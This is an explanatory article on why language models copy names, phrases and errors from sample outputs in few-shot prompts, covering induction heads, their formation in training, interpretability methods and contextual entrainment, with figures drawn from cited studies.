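# How language models copy from the examples in their prompts: induction heads and the verbatim reuse of sample outputs

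## What does it mean for a model to reuse its examples?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats the process. A user can describe a job in the prompt and can also include finished work to show what a good result looks like. Each piece of finished work is a sample output, which research papers also call an exemplar or a demonstration. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of sample outputs, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

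Sample outputs usually improve results, but the model sometimes copies details from them that don't belong in the new output. For example, a letter to a new customer may keep the name of the customer in the sample, a promise that nobody made to the new customer, or a spelling mistake.

### Why people put sample outputs in prompts

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, contrasts few-shot prompting with fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) through further training. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, so the examples affect only the runs that include them. The guide's sample prompt contains three short product reviews, each with a one-word label, and the model has to label the next review in the same way. Anthropic's *multishot prompting* recommends three to five examples. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*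 (2025), a guide for life scientists, gives two to ten as typical and mentions newer work that uses hundreds or thousands.

One example can show a model many details that would take a page of instructions to list. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Showing the format alone can help a great deal. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, sorted items into four classes. Its F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.525 without examples and rose sharply with one. According to the study, the model could already sort the items and lacked only the form of the answer. With eight examples, its score fell back to 0.553. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini dipped with one example but rose from 0.845 with none to 0.897 with eight.

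An example only partly specifies a task. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), models had to assign codes to text and mark the exact words that served as evidence. With one example in the prompt, better-structured instructions still raised scores by an average of about 17 points for marking the words and about 5 for choosing the code.

Reuse becomes a problem because a sample output doesn't mark which of its features are required and which are incidental. Along with the format its author wanted to show, it contains a particular name, date and spelling. Anthropic advises developers to vary their examples enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* lists verbatim reuse of sample phrases as a common failure and advises developers to ask for variation.

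The guide's own demonstration shows how small that variation can be. Its prompt, for a fictional phone company, includes the phrases "Let me check that for you—one moment, please" and "I'll retrieve the latest details for you now", and allows the model to vary them. The guide's sample reply combines them into "Let me check the latest details for you—one moment, please".

### An invented case

The two letters below are inventions, and so are the people and firms in them. A developer wants a model to answer complaints and puts this sample output in the prompt:

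> Dear Orla, thank you for writing to Fenwick Lamps. We will make this right by Friday. You should recieve a new shade.

The new task is a reply to Tomas, who has complained to a different firm, Harrow Kettles, about a cracked kettle. The model returns:

> Dear Orla, thank you for writing to Harrow Kettles. We will make this right by Friday. You should recieve a new kettle.

The model copied Orla's name, the Friday promise and the misspelling of "receive" into the letter. Researchers call this exemplar leakage, meaning that an output contains content that belongs to a sample output and not to the task. The developer wanted some of the reuse, such as the greeting, the thanks and the length. The model also correctly replaced Fenwick Lamps and the shade with the new firm and goods, so any explanation has to cover the changes as well as the repeats.

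### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A misspelling such as "recieve" probably takes more than one token too.

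The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each position in the text has its own residual stream, which serves as the model's working state at that position. The stream holds a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and layers pass information to later layers only through it.

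A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head can use information only from its own position and earlier ones. The feed-forward network transforms the state at each position separately.

So whatever the reply to Tomas takes from the letter to Orla, whether a name or a tone, attention heads carried it there. Elhage and colleagues describe a simplified transformer with no attention, which can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but no earlier token in the prompt can influence its prediction.

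A head does two separable things. It computes a weight for each position it can draw on, by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each of the others; the weights add up to one, and they amount to where the head looks. It also extracts a "value" from each position, multiplies it by the weight, and adds the total to the current state, which is what the head writes. In symbols, the head adds to position *i* the quantity

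$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the state at position *j*, $a_{ij}$ is the weight on that position, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that sets what the head extracts and in what form it writes the result.

A head can attend to a word in an example without copying it. Suppose a head working at "Dear" in the new letter puts most of its attention weight on "Orla" in the old one. It might write information that favours the token "Orla". Another head could attend to the same token and write only that a customer's name comes next.

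After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of token *w*, its probability is

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

so that one extra point on a logit multiplies the token's odds against any other token by about 2.7. Take made-up numbers and pretend that only three tokens can follow "Dear": "Tomas" with a logit of 5, "Orla" with 4 and "Sir" with 1. The probabilities come to 72%, 27% and 1%. If one head now adds 2 points to "Orla", the order flips, and "Orla" has 73% against 27% for "Tomas". A modest push in the wrong place is enough to put the wrong name in a letter.

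Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final logits are, apart from a rescaling step, a sum of contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward network and the original token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can use it to calculate how much a given head directly added to the logit for "Orla". The model then picks one token based on the probabilities, appends it, and runs again on the longer text. If it picks "Orla", that becomes part of the context for every later token.

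### Three ways to look inside

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and then measure how the prediction changes. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can put a model into internal states that do not arise in normal use, which makes the result harder to trust.

Activation patching overwrites part of one run with values saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues take a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and put it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that state was enough to cause the difference.

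The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the state at a middle layer to show the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The result is approximate, because later layers can overwrite the top-ranked token, and the model may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked token.

### Kinds of reuse

The faulty letter contains five kinds of reuse, and they differ in what the two texts have in common.

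| What carries over | In the reply to Tomas | What the two texts share |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Orla" | The same word, now false |
| Phrases | "We will make this right by Friday" | A run of words in the same order |
| Errors | "recieve" | The same string, for a misspelling; a faulty rule can recur in new words |
| Order of parts | Greeting, thanks, promise, remedy | The sequence, whatever the wording |
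| Tone | Brisk and courteous, with no apology | No particular words |

A text search will find the names, phrases and misspellings, and later sections cover how researchers measure the rest. Models can repeat errors even when the context marks them as errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that issue calls to software tools and found that they tended to repeat a call that had just failed. It separated the effect of having the failed call in the context at all from the additional effect of marking it as failed. These effects were 21.7 and 2.2 in the smallest model, and 9.4 and 3.3 in Llama-3.2-1B, the largest of the five listed. The result is at most suggestive for letters like Orla's, because these models are tiny by current standards and the failed call was not a sample output.

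Reuse of order is harder to identify. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) had models write a sentence that used four concepts in a set order. Some prompts included an ideal example built on the template "My favorite words are A, B, C, and D". With the example, models followed the set order more closely and wrote less varied sentences, but they also often dropped the template and wrote a natural sentence.

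A word in a prompt can also influence an output without appearing in it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in the prompts of five frontier models and had them write stories. The word never appeared in the stories, but it affected their topics, imagery and settings, and a guesser could match story and secret up to 79% of the time. When told to hide the word, the models steered so far away from it that the avoidance was itself detectable. The effect vanished in short jokes, since the models tended to produce one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. A secret word is not a sample letter, but the experiment shows that a prompt can shape a text through a word that the text never uses.

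### Copying the prompt and recalling the training data

A model can draw only on its prompt and its trained weights, and either can lead it to reproduce text that somebody else wrote. Reproducing a passage from the training data is called recall. Recall can also happen with a few-shot prompt, where it is easy to mistake for copying from the examples.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a clear case of a model recalling text from its weights rather than copying it from the prompt. Given several multiple-choice science questions as examples, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base output further questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, it reproduced worked solutions along with the questions. The examples may have cued the recall.

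Induction heads use information in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a model cannot know from training.

It is easy to tell whether Orla's name came from the prompt or from training. If we put an unusual name in the sample letter instead and it turns up in the reply to Tomas, it came from the prompt. "Thank you for writing to" is harder to trace because it appears in the sample and surely in a great many letters in the training data too. The only fair test is to check how often the phrase appears with a zero-shot prompt. "Recieve" needs the same comparison because it is a common misspelling. The prompt and training can also favor different outputs, as when the models in the word-order test drifted from the template to ordinary prose. *Competition of Mechanisms*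 (2024) traces this kind of conflict inside a model, between learned facts and counterfactual statements.

### The question

Token-by-token copying by an induction head is an obvious candidate to explain the reuse of "Orla", "by Friday" and "recieve", since each string appears in the sample. It seems a poor explanation for the reuse of order and tone. But a shared string does not prove that a head copied it. A model that had inferred from the sample that these letters always promise a remedy by Friday would write the same sentence, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the output alone.

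## How does an induction head copy a sequence of tokens?

If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A has just come up again, an induction head raises the logit of B. Olsson and colleagues write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it holds whatever A and B are. In the letter to Tomas, the model has just written "Dear" (A) and the sample letter contains "Dear Orla", so the head raises the logit of "Orla" (B).

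### Two heads in sequence

One attention head can't do this alone. At the new "Dear", the head has to attend to "Orla" in the sample. But before the first layer, each position holds only its own token, so nothing at the position of "Orla" shows that "Dear" came before it.

A single layer can only copy more crudely. Elhage and colleagues studied a one-layer model with no feed-forward networks and found that 10 of its 12 heads were mostly copying. These heads attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on training statistics, and raised the logits of those same tokens. Where a head attends and what it writes are determined separately, so a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

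With two layers, a pair of heads can do the job in three steps (here and below, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token):

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one just before it and copies what it finds. The state at "Orla" now holds the token "Orla" and also a mark for "Dear", the token before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Dear" compares its query with these marks. The mark at "Orla" matches, so "Orla" gets most of the attention weight.
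3. The induction head reads the token at that position and writes it into the current state in a form that raises the logit of "Orla".

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the output of the first head feeds into the keys of the second. In symbols, let $t_j$ be the token at position *j*, $e(t)$ the numbers that represent a token, and $m(t)$ the mark that the previous-token head writes. After the first step the state at position *j* is roughly

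$$x_j = e(t_j) + m(t_{j-1})$$

The induction head at position *i* then gives position *j* the score

$$s_{ij} = q(t_i) \cdot k(t_{j-1})$$

where *q* is the query from the current token and *k* is the key from the mark. In an induction head the weights make this score high when $t_{j-1}$ and $t_i$ are the same token. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Say there are 100 positions, the one match scores 8 and the rest score 0. The match then gets $e^8/(e^8+99)$, or about 97% of the attention.

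The token $t_j$ doesn't appear in the score and matters only in the third step, when the head copies it. The rule therefore works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues checked this by running a two-layer model on a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

If the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text. The value there is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

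Some models may have a second way to do this. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of it in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this method, the earlier head attends from the new "Dear" to the old "Dear" and copies the old one's position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This works only if the model keeps positions in the residual stream. Models with rotary attention, which handles position differently, do not.

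### How researchers score a head

Researchers test for the two halves of the rule separately, on random tokens. The *induction score* measures prefix matching, that is, whether the head attends to the right place. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, computed it on a sequence of 1,000 common tokens followed by an exact repeat:

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

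Here *N* is the length of the sequence before it repeats, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, *N* is 5. The second A is at position 6, and the formula uses its attention to position 2, which holds the first B. The formula averages this weight with the corresponding weights for the second B, C and D. A perfect induction head scores 1. When *N* is 1,000, a head that spread its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens would score about 0.0007.

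The second test, the copying criterion, measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, calculated how much the head's output directly raised the logit of each, and measured the share of that increase that went to the attended token. They rescaled this share to run from −1 to 1. A head counts as an induction head if it does well on both tests.

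Real heads vary in how well they match prefixes and copy tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, and it repeated names and whole sentences from earlier in a text. Another head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. It attended to the right place but did little to make the model predict the token it found there. That head helped with translation, where a literal copy would be wrong, and it is an early hint of concept induction heads, which copy meanings.

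Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. Bajaj and colleagues studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that most heads within a model scored about the same. The average score ranged from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in Mistral-7B. It is hard to see how both descriptions could be right about the same kind of head. At the least, "the 50 strongest induction heads" in these models are the top of a ranking and might not be a distinct group.

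In small models, researchers can also find induction heads by examining the weights. Elhage and colleagues multiplied a head's matrices into one large table showing how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, so they summarised it by its eigenvalues, which are mostly positive if tokens tend to raise their own logits. They did the same for the matching step. All the induction heads in their two-layer model were at the extreme positive end on both measures. The test isn't proof, since a head whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

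Olsson and colleagues found that weight-based measures of this kind agreed well with the behavioural scores in small attention-only models. Their matching measure uses a sample text to identify the earlier previous-token heads, so it is not purely weight-based. They couldn't reverse-engineer induction heads in models with feed-forward networks, which practically every model in use has.

### From one push to a long copy

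How much an induction head matters depends on the probability the token already had. If that probability is *p*, and the head raises the token's logit by *d* while the other logits stay the same, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^d}{1 - p + p\,e^d}$$

Raising a token's logit by 3 increases its probability from 1% to about 17%, and raising it by 6 increases it to about 80%. Several heads together can produce this increase.

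Now suppose that at each step the model continues a copy with probability *p*. It copies 20 tokens in a row with probability $p^{20}$:

| Chance of continuing at each step | Chance of 20 tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.5 | about one in a million |

So the chance of copying each word strongly affects how often a model copies long runs verbatim. A model would reproduce all seven words of "We will make this right by Friday" 70% of the time if it had a 0.95 chance of copying each word, and less than 1% of the time if that chance were 0.5.

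The table treats every step as equally likely, but in practice the later steps should be easier. The circuit handles one token at a time, and each token the model copies becomes the current token for the next match. Once the model writes "We", the induction head attends to the word after the earlier "We" and promotes "will". Once the model writes "will", the head promotes "make", and so on.

The evidence also gets less ambiguous as the run grows. According to Olsson and colleagues, many induction heads match several preceding tokens, not just one. Almost anything could follow "by", but "make this right by" has probably occurred only once in the prompt. Suppose the first token of a 20-token run has a 17% chance of being copied, the second 80%, and the other eighteen 95% each. The chance of copying the whole run is 5% at the outset and rises to 40% once the first two tokens have been copied.

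These figures assume that the model samples each token according to its probability. If the software always takes the most probable token instead, it is certain to copy any token with a probability above 50%, and the copying continues until some other token is more probable than the next one in the sequence.

Bajaj and colleagues tested the effect of a single match. They gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. An induction head should promote the word that followed it in the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out the effect of natural pairs like "blue" and "sky". The base models, which had no further training to follow instructions, gave the right word a probability of 0.06% (Mistral), 0.10% (Llama), 0.17% (Qwen) and 7% (Gemma). Guessing at random from the list would give 0.2%. Mistral was more likely to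 write the repeated word again than the right one.

In a second experiment, they gave Llama and Qwen nine lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and had the models copy a tenth. The models gave the next letter a probability of 0.97 or more. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a long match, because the nine examples also indicate that the task is to copy. Still, the result shows how much the probability of a copying step depends on the surrounding context.

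We can apply the same account to the letter to Tomas. After "Dear", an induction head promotes "Orla", then the comma and "thank you for writing to". It next promotes "Fenwick", as in the sample, but the rest of the model must have favoured "Harrow" more strongly, so the copying stopped. Tomas's complaint presumably contains "Harrow Kettles", so an induction head could then have correctly supplied "Kettles" after "Harrow". The full stop matches the sample again, and copying can resume with "We will make this right by Friday".

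An induction head could also copy a misspelling such as "recieve". If the word takes two or more tokens, the head can make the second more likely after the first, whether or not the spelling is correct. Olsson and colleagues observed this with an unusual name in the opening of *Harry Potter*. "The Dursleys" takes four tokens, and models became much better at predicting the last one once induction heads had formed. But this is only a possible explanation for a copied misspelling, since matching text alone can't show that an induction head copied it.

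### When a token has several earlier successors

Common tokens usually occur many times in a prompt, with different tokens after them. In the sample letter, one full stop comes before "We" and another before "You", so a head that matches only the full stop has two candidates for the next token.

If two equally good matches are followed by different tokens, each match gets about half of the attention. The head's output is proportional to the attention weight, so the head raises two tokens' logits by 3 each instead of raising one token's by 6. If both tokens started at a probability of 1%, each ends up at about 15%, whereas a single candidate would have reached 80%. For the same reason, three sample letters to three different customers should raise the probability of any one name less than three letters to Orla would raise hers.

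Induction heads can also make predictions worse. In the *Harry Potter* passage, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice, and then the text mentions "Mrs Potter" for the first time. Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting "Potter" as induction heads formed, because they now predicted "Dursley" again, the same mistake as addressing Tomas as Orla.

Some induction heads use more of the context to choose which token to copy. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from blocks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order, so the token after "c" depends on which block the "c" is in. Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Induction heads in later layers, but not earlier ones, learned to attend to the successor from the right kind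 of block.

Saanum and colleagues found the same difference in ordinary English. Their prompt mentioned San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate bridge. The last sentence mentioned the Alamo again and stopped at "San". A head in one of the later layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a head near the start of the model attended about equally to both.

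The previous-token heads seem to help with this choice. Saanum and colleagues switched off one such head in the layer just before an induction head. The induction head still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for the successor from the right block. The previous-token head apparently passes on information about the wider context as well as the previous token, while other heads can supply the basic match.

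So an induction head may favour a stale detail less when the surrounding text suggests a different one. This protects the letter only partly, because "Dear" comes at the start, with little text before it to distinguish one letter from another.

### How the heads form in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They defined in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, where loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

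In every model with more than one layer, this gap jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the 500th token then got on average about one and a half times the probability of the 50th. The jump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. For large models that is perhaps 1 or 2% of training. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Neither the heads nor the jump appeared in one-layer models.

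The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the jump. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each position's key blend in the key of the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. This does the work of the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with the change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

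The change is so sudden because the two heads are of little use for copying without each other, and a good match doesn't help until the model can also turn it into the right output. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer models on a small task with pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters, and the model had to label a third picture that matched one of them. The labels changed at random between prompts, so the model could not memorise them.

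At first the models only learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, so they were right half the time. Then accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues held parts of the network fixed during training to see which parts were delaying the others, and traced this jump to three subcircuits that each developed smoothly. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier research had largely treated as easy.

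*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a still simpler model, a minimal two-layer transformer trained on a labelling task. It proves that, under idealised assumptions, 19 numbers describe everything this model can learn. In the experiments, only three of these numbers grew large, and they correspond to the three steps above: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the right label, and one outputs that label. The three always emerge in a fixed order. The total time they take to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes learning take about four times as long.

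Their proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the model trains on every possible example at once. The exact rate is unlikely to hold for a commercial model, but the result fits the idea that induction heads are easy and natural for a transformer to learn.

Induction heads also don't seem to need special training data. Most of the models that Olsson and colleagues studied were trained on a mixture of web pages, books and Python code, but the same jump appeared when they trained small models on books alone. Tom Lieberum, in a comment published with their paper, reported that models could easily learn induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens. He suspected that learning it depends on how useful induction is for predicting the data. Ordinary prose often repeats names and phrases, so induction is often useful for predicting it.

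### How good the evidence is

For very small models the evidence is strong, because researchers can read the circuit from the weights and also remove heads to see what happens. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models with no feed-forward networks, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They never ran ablations on their large models, because the cost was too high. They graded their own evidence as follows:

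| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge the main alternative explanation, that the jump may mark when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would let it build induction heads and many other circuits at once. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so events that look simultaneous might not be. Their case is weaker for the end of training than for the jump, because other mechanisms could develop later without changing the measure.

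For induction heads to explain the reuse of sample outputs, large models only need to have heads that copy strings, whether or not those heads do most in-context learning. The evidence for such copying is more direct than the evidence about in-context learning as a whole. Olsson and colleagues tested individual heads on random tokens in models of up to 13 billion parameters and found some that copied strings. In their 24- and 40-layer models, most of these heads were in the first half of the network, so many later layers can strengthen or cancel the effect of these heads. The largest models also had a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit, an early sign of copy suppression.

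The simple three-step account doesn't fully describe even a two-layer model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, replaced the attention of the heads in such models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's usefulness survived. A previous-token head that attended only to the token before the current one kept 99%. An induction head that attended only to exact matches, or to the start of the text, kept about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, so about a quarter of the induction head's usefulness comes from attention that these rules don't cover. Scherlis also found that the head's output is partly fuzzy and favours tokens with similar meanings.

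Ablation can also understate the role of induction heads, because one head can make up for the loss of another. In the character task of Singh and colleagues, the strongest induction head alone got about 98% of answers right, and so did the network without that head. Removing one head at a time would therefore have made almost all of them look unimportant.

In larger models, the effect appears only after many heads are removed at once. When Bajaj and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the right next letter in the list-copying task fell from 0.98 to 0.28. Removing 50 random heads with lower scores reduced it only to 0.90. Removing 100 random heads did nearly as much damage as removing the 100 highest-scoring ones, with probabilities of 0.21 and 0.12. The heads matter for deliberate copying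 in a model of this size, but Bajaj and colleagues caution that results may differ in the largest models, which they did not test.

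## Does a word become more likely just because it appeared in the prompt?

An induction head promotes "Orla" after "Dear" because "Dear" came just before "Orla" in the sample letter. If the model instead opens its reply to Tomas with "Hello", which isn't in the sample, the induction head has no earlier occurrence to match and so has almost no effect. But "Orla" is probably still more likely than it would be without the sample.

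A language model gives a token a higher logit merely because the token occurred earlier in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) named this effect contextual entrainment. Unlike induction, entrainment doesn't need a repeated prefix. The size of the effect also depends on what the context means, whereas induction works even on random tokens.

### One fact, then a question

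Niu and colleagues built their prompts from a collection of simple facts, such as the capital of Canada. Each prompt had a short context followed by an unfinished answer to a question. They then compared the logit of one token from the context with the logit the same token had when the model saw the question alone. These are their contexts for "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are":

| Type of context | Example | Token tracked |
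|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The tracked token's logit rose in all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 4 to 5 points for the first three types of context:

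| Type of context | Logit of tracked token | Probability of tracked token | Probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.9 → 13.0 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.1 → 8.0 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.2 → 7.2 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The random contexts are the best evidence that this isn't induction. "Promotion" stands alone at the start of the prompt, so no word comes before it that the question could repeat. The cruder copying that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models might be responsible. The related contexts are weaker evidence. In the banana example, "are" comes just before "white" and is also the last word of the question, so an induction head could account for part of the rise.

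Across the five models, an irrelevant or random context made the tracked token roughly 10 to 100 times as probable. But the starting probabilities were so small that tokens like "Promotion" still averaged well under 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. The correct answer's logit remained about 8 points higher, making it about 3,000 times as probable. Entrainment alone will therefore seldom put a stray word from the prompt into the output.

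A rise of 4 points adds much more to a word's probability if the word already had a fair chance. By the formula in the previous section, it takes a word from 5% to 74%, but from 0.01% to only 0.5%. So I expect entrainment to matter most for words that fit the slot, such as a first name after a greeting or a weekday after "by".

Meaning affects the result. A related context can help even when it doesn't contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but it favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian came first. False contexts also had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia".

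### Whole sentences

A sample output usually contains whole sentences that a model could repeat. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more probable a sentence becomes as an answer when it is already in the prompt. Let *c* be the sentence, made of tokens $c_1$ to $c_L$, and let *q* be the question. Their measure is

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[\log p(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log p(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

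where $c_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the sentence that come before $c_i$. The first term is the log-probability of the token when the sentence is in the prompt, and the second is its log-probability when only the question is there. The average for Llama-3.1-8B on factual sentences was 2.11, so each token became about 8 times as probable, taking the geometric average.

Liu and Chu studied 26 models from seven families, using facts and also opinion statements based on a worldwide survey of values. A typical test put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured the probability of the Paris sentence as the answer. That probability rose even though the sentence doesn't answer the question. It also rose for false sentences about Tokyo.

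This measure mixes entrainment with induction. The software feeds the model the sentence one token at a time, regardless of what the model would have chosen. Once "Paris is" is in the answer, an induction head can match it to the earlier "Paris is" in the prompt, which is followed by "part". Only the first token shows whether a word's probability rises without such a cue, and the formula averages that token with all the others.

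Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and checked whether the right answer appeared. This table gives the accuracy of three of the models:

| Model | No context | True sentence about something else | False sentence about the subject of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |

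One irrelevant sentence in the prompt can greatly lower a base model's accuracy, and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) reduces this effect without removing it. Liu and Chu also put each model's own earlier answer in the prompt, where copying should have left accuracy about the same. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B instead fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, so at least in that model, context must also cause errors in some way other than copying.

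### Does the effect shrink in larger models?

The answer depends on the context and on the measure. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the next-token test on seven Cerebras-GPT models, an older open family that ranges from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The rise in the logit of the tracked token was:

| Type of context | Smallest model | Largest model |
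|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The power law fitted to the effect was $E(N) = aN^b$, where *N* is the number of parameters. The exponent *b* was −0.33 for counterfactual contexts and +0.22 for random ones, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the effect of counterfactual contexts by about 20% and raises that of random contexts by about 16%. The exponents had the same signs in Pythia, a second family of open models.

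Kukreja and colleagues think that larger models have stronger tendencies both to copy whatever is in the context and to filter out content that conflicts with what they learned in training. A random word does not conflict with that learning, so it would not be filtered out. The researchers inferred this from the models' outputs and did not examine any attention heads.

Kukreja and colleagues also used different counterfactual contexts from Niu and colleagues, whose false statements were about a subject other than the one in the question. Kukreja and colleagues put "The capital of Germany is Munich." before "The capital of Germany is". The question repeats the false sentence up to its last word, which is an ideal cue for an induction head. The large drop in that row may therefore show that larger models override induction when they have learned the fact.

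Liu and Chu compared 20 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their sentence measure fell as model size increased, except for false factual sentences, where it rose slightly. For opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in its 32-billion-parameter model. This means each token became about 50 times as probable in the small model and about 28 times as probable in the large one.

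These results are hard to reconcile. The opinion statement in the prompt was about a different question from the one the model had to answer, so its effect might be expected to grow, as it did with Kukreja and colleagues' irrelevant contexts. Part of the fall could come from the measure. Unlike a logit, a log-probability can't rise above zero, and a larger model usually gives an ordinary sentence a higher probability to begin with, which leaves less room for a gain.

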